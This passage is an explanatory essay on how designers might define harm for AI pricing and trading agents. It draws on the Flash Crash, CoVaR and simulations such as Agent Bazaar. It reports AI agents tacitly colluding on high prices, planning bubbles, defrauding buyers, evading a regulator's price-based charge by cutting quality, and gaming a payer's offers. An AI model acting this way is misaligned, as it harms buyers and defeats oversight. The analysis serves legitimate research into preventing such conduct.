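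The agent might add that another trader would have bought the heaters an hour later, so its purchase made no difference. Richens and colleagues consider a similar excuse from a thief whose victim was about to be robbed by somebody else. They answer it by measuring only the direct effect of the theft. They compare what happened with a world where the first thief stays away and the second still does nothing, as in the actual case. By the same calculation, the agent would be responsible for the households' losses. But they don't always exclude indirect effects, since the purpose of an action is sometimes to prevent something worse, so whether to count them is also the designer's choice.

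The agent's price does no harm by the competitive baseline, because with only 100 heaters in town, many small competing sellers would also end up charging about 140 dollars. If there were 150 heaters, competing sellers would charge 90 dollars and sell them all, but a single owner would earn more by charging 120 and leaving 30 in the warehouse. The households' total gain would then be 7,200 dollars instead of 11,250, and the baseline would count that loss as harm. Most people would probably agree that an agent shouldn't withhold heaters during a snowstorm to raise their price, but they are much less likely to agree on whether it may sell every heater at 140 dollars.

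## Failure of a whole market

A whole market can break down even when no participant does anything that looks dangerous on its own. Prices may collapse within minutes, most sellers may go bankrupt, or buyers may stay away because they no longer trust what is on sale.

Suppose five funds own the same share, and each has a rule against selling more than 1,000 shares a minute. The market can absorb 3,000 a minute at close to the current price. If one fund sells at its limit, the price hardly moves. If all five do, 5,000 shares a minute reach the market and the price collapses, although every fund has followed its rule.

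Let $s$ be the state of the whole market, $s^i$ the part that describes agent $i$, and $U_i$ the set of states that agent $i$ must avoid. If $F$ is the set of states in which the market has failed or can no longer be saved, a joint unsafe state is one where

$$s\in F\quad\text{and}\quad s^i\notin U_i\ \text{ for every agent } i$$

Each fund could run a perfect check on its own cash, orders and losses and find nothing wrong.

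### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The regulators' joint report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), describes two connected failures.

The first was in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of that size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more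 than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to resell them. They found few other buyers, so they sold to one another. Each resale added to the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

A simplified model shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose other business accounts for $B$ contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times. Total volume $V$ then follows

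$$V_{t+1}=B+0.09\,m\,V_t$$

If each contract changes hands once, volume settles at about 1.1 times $B$. If each changes hands ten times, volume settles at ten times $B$, and the program sells about nine times as fast as in the first case. If each changes hands more than 11 times, volume grows without limit. Other trading also surged that afternoon, so the loop explains only part of what happened, but resales were frequent. In about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, while the price fell 1.7 per cent.

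The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51 pm.

The second failure was in individual shares, and safety rules helped to cause it. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could check for faulty data or excessive losses. That is sensible for one firm, but many systems paused at once, and a significant number of firms then left the market altogether. The only offers to buy some shares were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares sold for a penny.

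Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse, but did not cause it, by taking the last available offers ahead of slower traders while the price was already moving. They also think such events probably do little damage to the market's ability to direct money to where it is useful.

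That is plausible for the market as a whole, since over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 pm sold within 10 per cent of their earlier price. It is little comfort to the people who got the worst prices, many of them small investors with standing orders to sell if a price fell. The exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so someone who sold a 40-dollar share for 15 dollars got it back, but someone who sold it for 20 dollars did not.

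### A firm's own risk and the system's

Financial firms often measure their risk by value at risk, a loss that they expect to exceed only rarely. If a bank's weekly value at risk is 10 per cent at the 99 per cent level, it should lose more than 10 per cent in only one week in a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, extended the idea to the whole financial system. CoVaR is the system's value at risk given that a particular firm is in a particular condition, and their main measure compares the firm's distress with an ordinary week:

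$$\Delta\text{CoVaR}^{\,i}=\text{CoVaR}^{\,\text{system}\,\mid\, i\text{ in distress}}-\text{CoVaR}^{\,\text{system}\,\mid\, i\text{ at its median}}$$

Here distress means that the firm's loss equals its own value at risk. If the firm's and the system's losses are jointly normal, the difference is $\rho\,\sigma_S\,z$, which does not depend on the firm's own volatility. In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between the firm's losses and the system's, $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the system's losses, and $z$ is about 2.33 at the 99 per cent level.

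The next table compares two invented firms in a system whose weekly losses have a standard deviation of 2 per cent.

| | Speculative fund | Ordinary bank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of its losses | 10% | 4% |
| Correlation with the system | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Its own value at risk | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| Its ΔCoVaR | 0.5 points | 3.7 points |

If a supervisor limited each firm's value at risk to 15 per cent, the fund would exceed the limit and the bank would not, although the bank's distress is associated with about eight times as much extra risk to the system as the fund's. A limit on each firm's probability of ruin could have the same flaw.

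Splitting the bank into ten identical smaller ones would not help. Each would have the same percentage losses as the original, and so the same ΔCoVaR, but would look too small to matter. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such firms "systemic as a herd".

"CoVaR" makes clear that ΔCoVaR is a statistical measure and doesn't show who caused what. A small bank that suffers in the same recessions as everyone else can have a high ΔCoVaR without hurting anybody. Risk tends to build up in calm periods, when recent data look reassuring, so the paper also offers a forward-looking version. Calculated at the end of 2006, that version would have predicted more than a third of the measure's actual level in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The paper used weekly share prices going back to 1971. A new market full of AI agents has no such history, which is one reason researchers simulate its failures.

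### Five firms in a price war

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, May 2026) presents two simulated markets for language models. In the first, five firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm starts with 500 in cash and pays 1 for each unit and 2 a day in overheads. About 30 buyers arrive each day. Each buyer looks at a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market for good.

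The table gives the results when each buyer compared three firms and the models had no special instructions about stability.

| Model running all five firms | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

With Gemini, firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. After most had failed, the survivor had no competition and raised its price to more than three times cost, so buyers benefited from the low prices only briefly. Sonnet's firms avoided a price war without being told to.

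Each rate comes from only three runs, with 15 firms in total. Firms in the same run tend to fail together, so each model has closer to three independent observations than 15. The gap between 13 failures and none is large enough to suggest that Gemini and Sonnet really differ in this market, but a gap between 0.87 and 0.67 is too small to support a conclusion like that.

The simulation is also unusually harsh. A tax takes 5 per cent of each firm's cash every day, so a firm that otherwise broke even would lose half its cash in about two weeks. In most real markets, a price of three times cost would attract new competitors.

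Strictly, this is a joint unsafe state only until the first bankruptcy, because a bankrupt firm has broken a limit of its own. Before then, every firm may still have cash even though prices are already too low for most of them to survive. At the end, the surviving firm is solvent and has broken no limit on ruin, but it is the only seller left in the market.

Karten and colleagues tried to prevent the crash with "stabilising" firms, which they instructed never to price below their costs, including overheads, and to hold their price when rivals went lower. With three of the five firms stabilising, bankruptcy rates fell to between 0.13 and 0.20 when each buyer saw only one firm, but stayed above 0.80 for Gemini and GPT when buyers compared three. When all five firms were stabilising and buyers compared three, Gemini's rate fell to 0.07.

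When buyers compared all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five were stabilising. This suggests that selling below cost is not the only danger. Every buyer probably goes to the cheapest firm, so a rival that charges a cent more sells nothing, though it has already paid for its stock and still has to pay its overheads. Easy comparison usually protects buyers from high prices, but it made this market less stable.

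### Stable prices and high prices

In the runs that stayed stable, prices settled between 1.45 and 2.69 times cost. These prices are all safe if an unsafe state is one where the market collapses, but they may all be unsafe if it is one where prices exceed the competitive level. Provided firms don't run out of stock, buyers who compare several identical products push the one-day competitive price down to about the cost of a unit. At that price, no firm can pay its overheads. By the strictest price-based definition, every price at which all five firms survive would therefore count as collusive.

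A more useful comparison is with the price that covers all costs. If five firms share 30 buyers equally, each sells six units a day, and overheads add a third of a unit's cost to each sale, so a firm breaks even at about 1.33, ignoring the tax. At 1.45 it earns 0.70 a day, a thin margin. At 2.69 it earns 8.14, almost twelve times as much, and the 30 buyers together pay about 37 a day more. Stability does not seem to require a price that high.

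The instructions set a price floor at average cost and a target price well above it. The floor stops the price war and leaves the firms free to compete above it. Holding the target whatever rivals do is closer to what a cartel asks of its members, but it lacks the punishment that economists look for in collusion, because a firm that never follows its rivals down can't punish them for a cut. The legal position would depend on how the firms came to use the same instructions. Five owners may have fixed prices if they adopted a common target together, but they have made no agreement if each decided independently not to sell at a loss.

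Karten and colleagues sum up each model's performance in an Economic Alignment Score, which averages four terms:

$$\tfrac14\Big[(1-b)(1-\sigma)+d\,(1-\phi)+m+p\Big]$$

Here $b$ is the bankruptcy rate, $\sigma$ is price volatility, $d$ is the rate at which buyers detect fraudulent sellers, $\phi$ is the rate of purchases from them, $m$ is the market survival rate and $p$ is the agents' profit. Each term is scaled against the best model, so a new model can change the scores of old ones. The term labelled welfare is $m$, and no term measures what buyers pay in the first market.

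A cartel could therefore score very well. With no bankruptcies, volatility or fraud, a cartel earning the highest possible profit would score 1. A competitive market earning a tenth of that profit under the same conditions would score 0.775, although buyers would be much better off in the competitive market.

Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to keep markets stable. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT 5.4 at 0.38. Training also raised the survival rate of surrounding firms without stabilising instructions from zero to 68 per cent. But prices settled near 2, about 50 per cent above the break-even level, and the score does not reward lowering them. Adding a term for consumer surplus to the score would be a simple improvement.

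### Fraud and lost trust

In the second market, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Buyers can't see a car's true quality before they pay. Some sellers are false identities run by a single fraudster, who advertises poor cars as good ones. When an identity's reputation falls below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fraudster replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8.

A poor car is worth 5,000 dollars in this simulation, so a buyer who pays 45,000 for one advertised as mint loses 40,000. With three false sellers among the twelve, fraud accounted for less than 5 per cent of revenue. With nine, the share was between 10 and 17 per cent, depending on which model acted for the buyers. The buyers avoided many of the bad offers, but they also bought less. Bids fell from about ten a round to six, so honest sellers probably lost business as well.

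Here one agent breaks a rule against fraud, so a list of that agent's unsafe states could include the fraud. The damage to trust is harder to assign to individual sales, because a buyer who has been cheated may refuse the next honest seller too. Honest sellers' reputation scores stayed near the maximum while false sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buying models didn't use this information consistently. When Karten and colleagues told the models to check prices against claimed quality and reputation, the fraudster's share of revenue fell by roughly 30 per cent in the tests with six false sellers.

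### Traders that hold back

Financial markets can also fail in a less visible way, when prices carry less information. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who know what an asset is worth before its price reflects that value. A speculator who buys a lot pushes the price towards that value and reduces the profit on every unit.

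Suppose an asset is worth 12 dollars more than its price, and each unit ordered raises the price by 1 dollar. If two speculators compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8 dollars, and each earns 16 dollars. If they collude and buy only 3 units each, the price rises by 6 dollars and each earns 18 dollars. The price then reflects half of the news about the asset's value, instead of two thirds. Each speculator is tempted to cheat, since one who buys 4.5 units while the other buys 3 would earn 20.25 dollars.

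In the simulation, two Q-learning programs replaced the speculators. Other traders bought and sold at random or without regard to the asset's value, and a market maker set the price. The programs could not communicate. Across 1,000 sessions for each setting, the programs' average profit was between the competitive and cartel levels, and it was highest when random trading was either very light or very heavy.

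These two cases had different causes. With little random trading, the price showed roughly what the other program had done. The programs learned to trade aggressively after a large price move, which reduced everyone's profit and discouraged cheating. With heavy random trading, the programs learned badly. If a large order coincided by chance with an unfavourable price move, the program underestimated that order's value, stopped trying it and never corrected the mistake. When the program overestimated an order's value, it kept choosing that order and so corrected the estimate. Dou and colleagues call the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

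This resembles the dispute over why pricing programs keep prices high, but here both explanations hold, under different conditions. In both cases other traders lose money and the market becomes less liquid, so an order of a given size moves the price further. No speculator breaks a trading limit, and a limit on risk is very unlikely to forbid speculators from trading less than they could.

The programs needed at least 20 million rounds to settle, and sometimes 50 billion. At one round per millisecond, that is between five and a half hours and about 19 months. A real market would probably change a good deal over 19 months.

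### Bubbles made by planning

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up study, gives the speculators the ability to plan in a market that also contains feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The speculators can buy together, wait for the feedback traders to push the price higher, and then sell together at a profit. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents the work to a wider audience.

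A joint plan to create and exploit a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once a bubble is large, each speculator would gain by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who didn't join in. The learning programs still found strategies that overcame both problems without communicating. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles, which made prices much less stable.

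Goldstein (2026) concludes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, that regulators can't judge AI trading programs one at a time, because each learns from an environment made up of the others. A bubble that programs create by trading with each other would not appear if each were tested alone against recorded prices, which is a strong argument for testing them together.

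Goldstein is less convincing on how well the results carry over to real markets. The paper argues that this is less of a worry than with human subjects, because programs can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of programs that use a table of estimates, but many language models can detect that a shop is simulated. Even a program that can't detect the difference will learn different behavior if the real market has different traders.

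### Agents that react alike

Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm with the same settings. They think this similarity makes collusion easier, though it isn't strictly necessary, and that it could arise in practice if many firms build on the same underlying models. They compare this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier.

Similarity can also make a crash worse. Suppose ten funds each sell a stock once its price has fallen by a set amount, and each fund's sale lowers the price by another percentage point. If all ten have set the limit at 4 per cent, bad news that lowers the price by 4 per cent makes all of them sell, and the total fall is 14 per cent. If their limits are 4, 6, 8 per cent and so on, the first fund sells, the fall reaches 5 per cent, and the selling stops. A 4 per cent limit is equally prudent for any one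 fund in both cases.

*Ex Machina*, a working paper on financial stability, compares two kinds of AI investor in a mutual fund, where investors who withdraw early can leave losses for those who stay. Q-learning investors acted together but withdrew too early, which made the fund more fragile. Investors run by language models followed theory more closely, but their beliefs differed and they coordinated less well. So diversity also has a drawback when the best outcome requires everyone to stay.

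### Bands, halts and order limits

Stock exchanges can't wait for economists to agree on when a market has failed. They use simple triggers, which amount to working definitions of an unsafe state. These are the main ones in the United States:

| Safeguard | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for one share | Price moves 5% from its average over the past five minutes (10% for most smaller companies) | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute halt if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
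| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close before 3:25 pm | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% below the previous close | Trading stops for the day |
| Pre-trade limit | A customer's order exceeds a limit that the broker has set | The broker rejects the order |

According to Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, the 5 per cent band applies to shares in the main indices that cost more than 3 dollars. Cheaper shares have wider bands. The market-wide figures come from Webull's *What are Circuit Breakers*. A rule from November 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors, but each broker chooses its own numbers for these pre-trade limits.

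The safeguards protect different people. A price band mainly helps someone whose order arrives when almost nobody is available to trade with. If a 40-dollar share had a band of 38 to 42 dollars, nobody could have sold it for a penny. But the band also delays an investor who urgently needs to sell. A market-wide halt gives everyone time to check their data and decide whether to return. Pre-trade limits protect the broker from a customer who can't pay, and other traders from the effects of a mistake. They might not have stopped the sale that set off the Flash Crash, because the fund meant to sell that much and presumably could afford to.

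The market-wide halts in force on May 6, 2010 didn't trigger. Today's probably would have, since the indices fell as far as about 9 per cent below the previous close. According to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2024), the price bands are meant to prevent trades at extreme prices, and the accompanying pauses are meant to let a price move when there is real news about a company.

All these triggers are quick because they use public prices or a broker's own records and don't require a finding of fault, but they detect only some failures. A share that lost 4 per cent every five minutes would halve in value in about 85 minutes without leaving its band. Neither a bubble that grows over several weeks nor speculators who trade too little would trigger anything. The safeguards also exist only where one institution can stop trading, which nobody can do in the market for a consumer good such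 as kettles.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, doubts that people will be able to anticipate how AI agents act at all. The paper proposes keeping some markets separate so that human traders can fall back on them if the others stop making sense.

### Responsibility for a joint state

Blame is hard to assign in the example of the five funds. If any one of them had not sold, the other four would still have sold 4,000 shares a minute, more than the 3,000 the market could absorb. Comparing the outcomes with and without each fund therefore shows no harm from any single fund, although together they caused all of it.

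A fairer rule would require each fund to follow a limit that would keep the market safe if every fund followed it. Here that limit is 600 shares a minute, but a fund can calculate it only if it knows that there are four others. With ten funds, the same limit would allow 6,000 shares a minute, and with only one, it would make that fund trade more slowly than necessary.

Responsibility therefore depends partly on what each agent could have observed. In the Flash Crash, the fund's program had access to warning signs. By 2:30 pm, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, well below the $4.1 billion that the fund was about to sell. The sale was still possible because new offers arrive all the time, but a program that took account of price could have slowed down. Whoever chose a program that ignored price bears some responsibility for that choice. The firms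 that withdrew had a better excuse, because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or how many others were leaving. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

A firm in Agent Bazaar sees its own costs and cash, and some of its rivals' prices from the day before. It can't see its rivals' cash, so it doesn't know how close they are to bankruptcy, but it can see whether it is selling below cost. An agent can often see its own contribution to a joint failure even when it can't see the whole failure, and a designer can reasonably hold it responsible for that contribution. This doesn't work for the speculators, who saw only past prices and the asset's value. That information was enough for them to collude but gave them no sign that holding back was harmful.

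An exchange or platform, which receives every order, can see more than a single firm can, and so can the developer of a model that many firms use. A shop that rents a pricing model has no way to count the rivals that rent the same one, but the developer does. The developer can also use one update to change how all these shops react to a price cut, which could start or end a price war.

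## Building the definition into an agent

Whoever controls a pricing agent, whether a shop owner, a platform or the developer of a shared model, has to turn a definition of harm into instructions a program can follow. Even in ordinary cases, the agent will act differently depending on which of the five candidate definitions of an unsafe state they choose.

### Five definitions applied to five cases

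The cases in the table come from the earlier examples, with an assumed 5 per cent cap on the probability of ruin. Losses are relative to the competitive price or, for the refund, to what the shop owes.

| Case | Agent's ruin | Collusive price | Loss to others | Market failure | Breach of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price on thin margins | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Collusive price | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe only with an agreement |
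| Price cut that halves a rival's profit | Safe | Safe | Safe if the rival can match it | Safe | Safe |
| Refused refund for a faulty drink | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Usually unsafe |
| Joint below-cost price war | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Usually safe |

Only the ruin definition rules out the competitive price. At that price, a firm with a fixed cost of 0.20 and little cash had a 32 per cent risk of ruin. The other four definitions leave out the owner's risk, although a market could fail if most of its firms ran on such thin margins.

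At the collusive price, the firm is much safer but buyers are worse off. The market keeps working, and the firms may not have broken any law if they made no agreement.

Relative to a baseline of the competitive price, the price cut does the rival no lasting harm, because the rival can match it. The cut would be unsafe if the baseline were yesterday's high prices.

Refusing a customer a 2 dollar refund doesn't endanger the shop, change its prices or disturb the market, so it doesn't count as unsafe under three definitions. The customer has still lost money and usually has a legal claim to it. Buyers might stop trusting the market if every shop refused refunds, but one refusal is far from enough to cause that.

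The ruin and market-failure definitions agree about the price war, but for different reasons. An agent designed to avoid only its own ruin would treat being the only firm left as safe, though that is bad for buyers. The price-based definition does not count the price war as unsafe because the price is too low, not too high. Competition law can stop a dominant firm from selling below cost to drive out its rivals, but five small firms that undercut one another are usually just competing.

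A cautious designer who forbids every state that is unsafe under any of the definitions would leave the agent no allowed price in the market with the fixed cost. The cap on ruin rules out prices below about 1.57, and the price-based definition rules out prices above 1.47.

### Forbidding, capping and charging

A designer can build a definition into an agent in three ways. Let $H_{g,t}$ be the loss that group $g$, such as customers or suppliers, suffers at step $t$. The designer can forbid a set of states outright, cap each group's expected loss, or subtract a charge for losses from the agent's reward:

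$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Forbid:}\quad & \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U)=0\ \text{ for every } t\\
\text{Cap:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t H_{g,t}\Big]\le d_g\ \text{ for every group } g\\
\text{Charge:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(r_t-\lambda\sum_g H_{g,t}\Big)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a vending agent receives 50 valid requests a month for $2 refunds. If the designer forbids any state in which a valid request stays unpaid for more than a week, the agent pays all 50. If the designer instead caps customers' losses at $10 a month, the agent refuses five. If the designer charges the agent $1.50 for each dollar customers lose, refusing a request saves $2 and costs $3, so the agent pays all 50.

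But suppose each refund also takes 5 dollars of staff time. Refusing now saves 7 dollars and still costs 3, so the charged agent refuses them all. That is the wrong result, because the shop owes the refunds however inconvenient they are to pay. A charge may be right for something like delivery noise, where some amount is worth tolerating and the shop knows best how much being quieter would cost. A prohibition works well when a program can recognise the harm and the harm is almost never justified.

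A cap needs a separate limit for each group, because a total doesn't show who loses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) measures the gains of buyers and sellers in two simulated markets. In the first, the products are identical and a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. The total surplus is 260 per period whether buyers receive all of it or none, so a cap on lost total surplus would never take effect there. In the second, which uses logit demand, language-model agents destroyed between 12.9 and 15 per cent of the competitive total. Joint monopoly would have destroyed 13.7 per cent, so some agents priced higher than a monopolist would.

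Separate caps can conflict. Meeting the cap on ruin requires a price of at least about 1.57, which costs buyers about 0.09 per shopper. If the designer caps buyers' losses at 0.05, no price satisfies both caps. With a cap of 0.10, the agent can choose any price from roughly 1.57 to 1.58.

Caps and charges are closely related, because many learning methods enforce a cap by charging the agent for harm, raising $\lambda$ while the harm is above the cap and lowering it when the harm is below. A designer who sets a cap chooses how much harm to accept but doesn't know how much reward the agent will give up to stay within the limit. If the designer fixes the charge instead, the penalty for each unit of harm is known but the amount of harm that will remain is not.

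### Charging for collusion

In the two-firm market, collusion at a price of 1.77 earns each firm an extra 0.097 per shopper per period and costs buyers 0.263. Suppose an authority measures the buyers' loss correctly and charges each firm half of it, about 0.13. Each firm then keeps 0.189, which is less than it would earn by competing.

The table repeats the calculation at other prices. Its last column shows what a firm keeps if the authority collects only 74 per cent of the full charge, which is just enough to cancel the gain at a price of 1.77.

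| Price | Profit | Half of buyers' loss | Kept after the full charge | Kept after 74% of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.57 | 0.262 | 0.045 | 0.216 | 0.228 |
| 1.63 | 0.283 | 0.072 | 0.210 | 0.229 |
| 1.77 | 0.320 | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.223 |
| 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.193 |

With the full charge, the firms do best at the competitive price. With the smaller charge, they would still gain by colluding at a price of about 1.63, where buyers lose a fifth of their surplus. The charge must cover about 89 per cent of the buyers' loss before the competitive price becomes the firms' best choice, so an authority that tested the charge only at a price of 1.77 would set it too low.

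Even a correct charge can raise a firm's risk of ruin when margins are thin. If a firm with the fixed cost raises its price to 1.57 to stay solvent, it would pay 0.045 and face a 44 per cent risk of ruin, compared with 32 per cent at the competitive price. The authority could avoid this by measuring harm from 1.57 instead, but it would need to know the firm's fixed cost and cash.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a market of language-model agents and adds a regulator that imposes a charge of this kind. The regulator calculates where the average price lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. The penalty depends on the probability of detection and on how much the firm has overcharged so far. The study compares this regulator with a warning that someone is monitoring the market and with the entry of a third firm.

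The agents never learn the regulator's formula and see only their profit after the charge. This makes the charge harder to game but also harder to learn from. Two rounds with identical prices can bring different profits because the firm has accumulated more overcharging by the second round. A Q-learning agent whose state held only last round's prices could not tell those rounds apart.

### Small firms and missing measurements

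The charge deters only a firm that expects to pay it. Suppose the authority bills the firm after 100 periods, when the owners have already withdrawn all the profits and left 1 unit of cash in it. The firm owes about 13 but can pay only 1. Collusion earned the owners an extra 9.7, so they come out 8.7 ahead. Any delay of more than about ten periods makes collusion profitable. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and collecting the charge every period would largely solve it.

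Uncertain detection has a similar effect. If the authority detects collusion in one period out of ten, it must charge at least 0.97 each time, or three periods' profit, to remove the gain. The less often it detects collusion, the larger the charge must be, and the more likely the charge is to exceed what the firm owns.

Unmeasured harm is harder to deal with. An authority that missed a third of the buyers' loss would charge each firm 0.088, less than the 0.097 it gains. Firms can also shift the harm to something the authority doesn't measure, such as quality. In the logit formula, shoppers care about quality minus price, so cutting quality by 0.30 hurts them as much as raising the price by 0.30. Suppose both firms keep their price at 1.47 but make a worse product that costs 0.70 instead of 1. Each again earns about 0.32 and buyers lose the same 0.26, but a charge calculated from prices would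 be zero.

### Asking everyone what an action costs them

An authority might avoid measuring harm itself by asking the people affected. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose this for learning agents. They use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard tool of auction theory. Each agent reports a value $v_i(a)$ for every joint action $a$. The mechanism picks the action $a^*$ with the highest total and charges agent $i$

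$$p_i=\max_a\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(a)-\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(a^*)$$

This is the difference between how well everyone else could have done without agent $i$ and how well they actually do.

Suppose a night delivery is worth 500 dollars to the kettle shop, and its neighbours value the sleep they would lose at 300 dollars. The shop would gain more than the neighbours would lose, so the mechanism allows the delivery and charges the shop 300 dollars. If the neighbours claimed a loss of 600 dollars to stop the delivery, the mechanism would cancel it and charge them 500 dollars, the shop's loss. That is more than their sleep is worth to them, so they do better by reporting their true loss. But the shop's 300 dollars goes to the mechanism, and the neighbours get no compensation for their lost sleep.

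For agents that plan ahead, Ng and colleagues prove that honest reports are best if everyone else reports honestly and all agents fully understand their environment. Real learning agents lack that full understanding, and the mechanism can fail when only some of them anticipate the charges. In one example, two agents want a treasure worth 100 to one and 90 to the other. If only the first subtracts the 90 it expects to pay, it reports 10, and the treasure goes to the agent that values it less.

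Another worked example is about pollution from two oil refineries, which make 20 cents a litre and can each produce 100 million litres a day. The second emits twice as much greenhouse gas per litre as the first. The table compares a fixed charge of 190 dollars a ton, the estimated damage, with a cap of 15,000 permits a day. The permits are sold in five auctions, and the winner of each pays the loser's bid.

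| Rule | Tons emitted per day | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| No charge or cap | 302,664 | $0 |
| Fixed charge | About 28,000 | $190 |
| Cap, refineries bid the full value of the permits | At most 15,000 | About $750 |
| Cap, Q-learners maximise their own profit | At most 15,000 | About $100 |
| Cap, Q-learners maximise joint profit | At most 15,000 | $0 |

In the last two rows, each bidding program saw only how many permits each refinery had won. The programs that maximised joint profit learned, without communicating, to bid so low that the permits became free. They were practically rewarded for cooperating, so this isn't evidence of spontaneous collusion. The programs that maximised their own profit still pushed the price well below the estimated damage.

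The cap kept working after the price had stopped measuring anything, which is a good argument for capping harm when agents can influence the price, at least where the harm is as easy to count as permits. Lost consumer surplus can't be capped this way because nobody can issue permits for it.

Ng and colleagues admit that nothing forces agents to take part in the mechanism outside platforms built for it. The mechanism also relies on agents being roughly equal in power, since an agent whose gains outweighed everyone else's losses would always get its way. In a shop, somebody would have to report values for thousands of customers, and the mechanism would leave out any group without a representative.

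### Paying an agent to do less harm

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, replaces the charge with a payment to the agent. A party that suffers from the agent's actions, such as an insurer or a platform, pays it to choose better ones. Helou calls this party the principal, but "the payer" is clearer here because the party need not own the agent.

The payer doesn't know what the agent wants, so it begins by experimenting. It offers a fixed payment for one action over a batch of episodes and watches how often the agent takes it, then raises or lowers the offer. This search closes in on the smallest payment that works:

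$$\tau^*_s(a)=\max_{a'}\big(Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\big)_+$$

Here $Q$ is the long-run value of an action to the agent, and the plus sign means the payment is never negative. If a dirty delivery route is worth 10 to the agent and a clean one 7, the payment is 3. Once the estimates are good enough, the payer uses an ordinary learning method to decide which actions to pay for. It would pay 3 for the clean route if the dirty one cost it 5.

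Helou proves that the combined reward of agent and payer approaches the best possible average over time. The proof assumes that the agent learns to respond well to whatever payments it faces and that every state comes up often enough for the payer to experiment there. A small simulation tests a simpler version, in which a Q-learner can take a fast but polluting action, a slower one, or a detour that reduces pollution. Without payments, it nearly always chose the fast action. A flat subsidy for the detour lowered pollution and raised the combined reward, but whoever set the subsidy already knew the agent's costs.

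This measure of welfare covers only the two parties to the payments. If one firm pays its rival to keep prices high, their combined profit rises, so welfare improves by this measure even though their customers are worse off. If the customers paid instead, they would be paying for a competitive price that many people think they should have had anyway. The agent could also refuse low offers at first to make the payer think it needed more. The assumption about how the agent learns rules this out, but a capable bargaining agent might well try it.

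### Tolls on single actions

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, puts a price on each action that affects the outside world, such as a payment, an email or a change to a database. The toll compares the action with a safe default that a contract has fixed in advance. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and for paying an invoice it is to prepare the payment for approval. With $L$ for the eventual loss, the toll on action $a$ with default $a^0$ is

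$$c(a)=\rho\big(L\mid a\big)-\rho\big(L\mid a^0\big)$$

The function $\rho$ measures risk and can give large losses extra weight. Chen's standard example is $\rho(L)=\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$. Suppose an invoice has a 1 per cent chance of causing a 100-dollar loss, and a draft carries no risk. The invoice's average loss is 1 dollar, but with $\gamma$ at 0.05 the toll is about 18 dollars.

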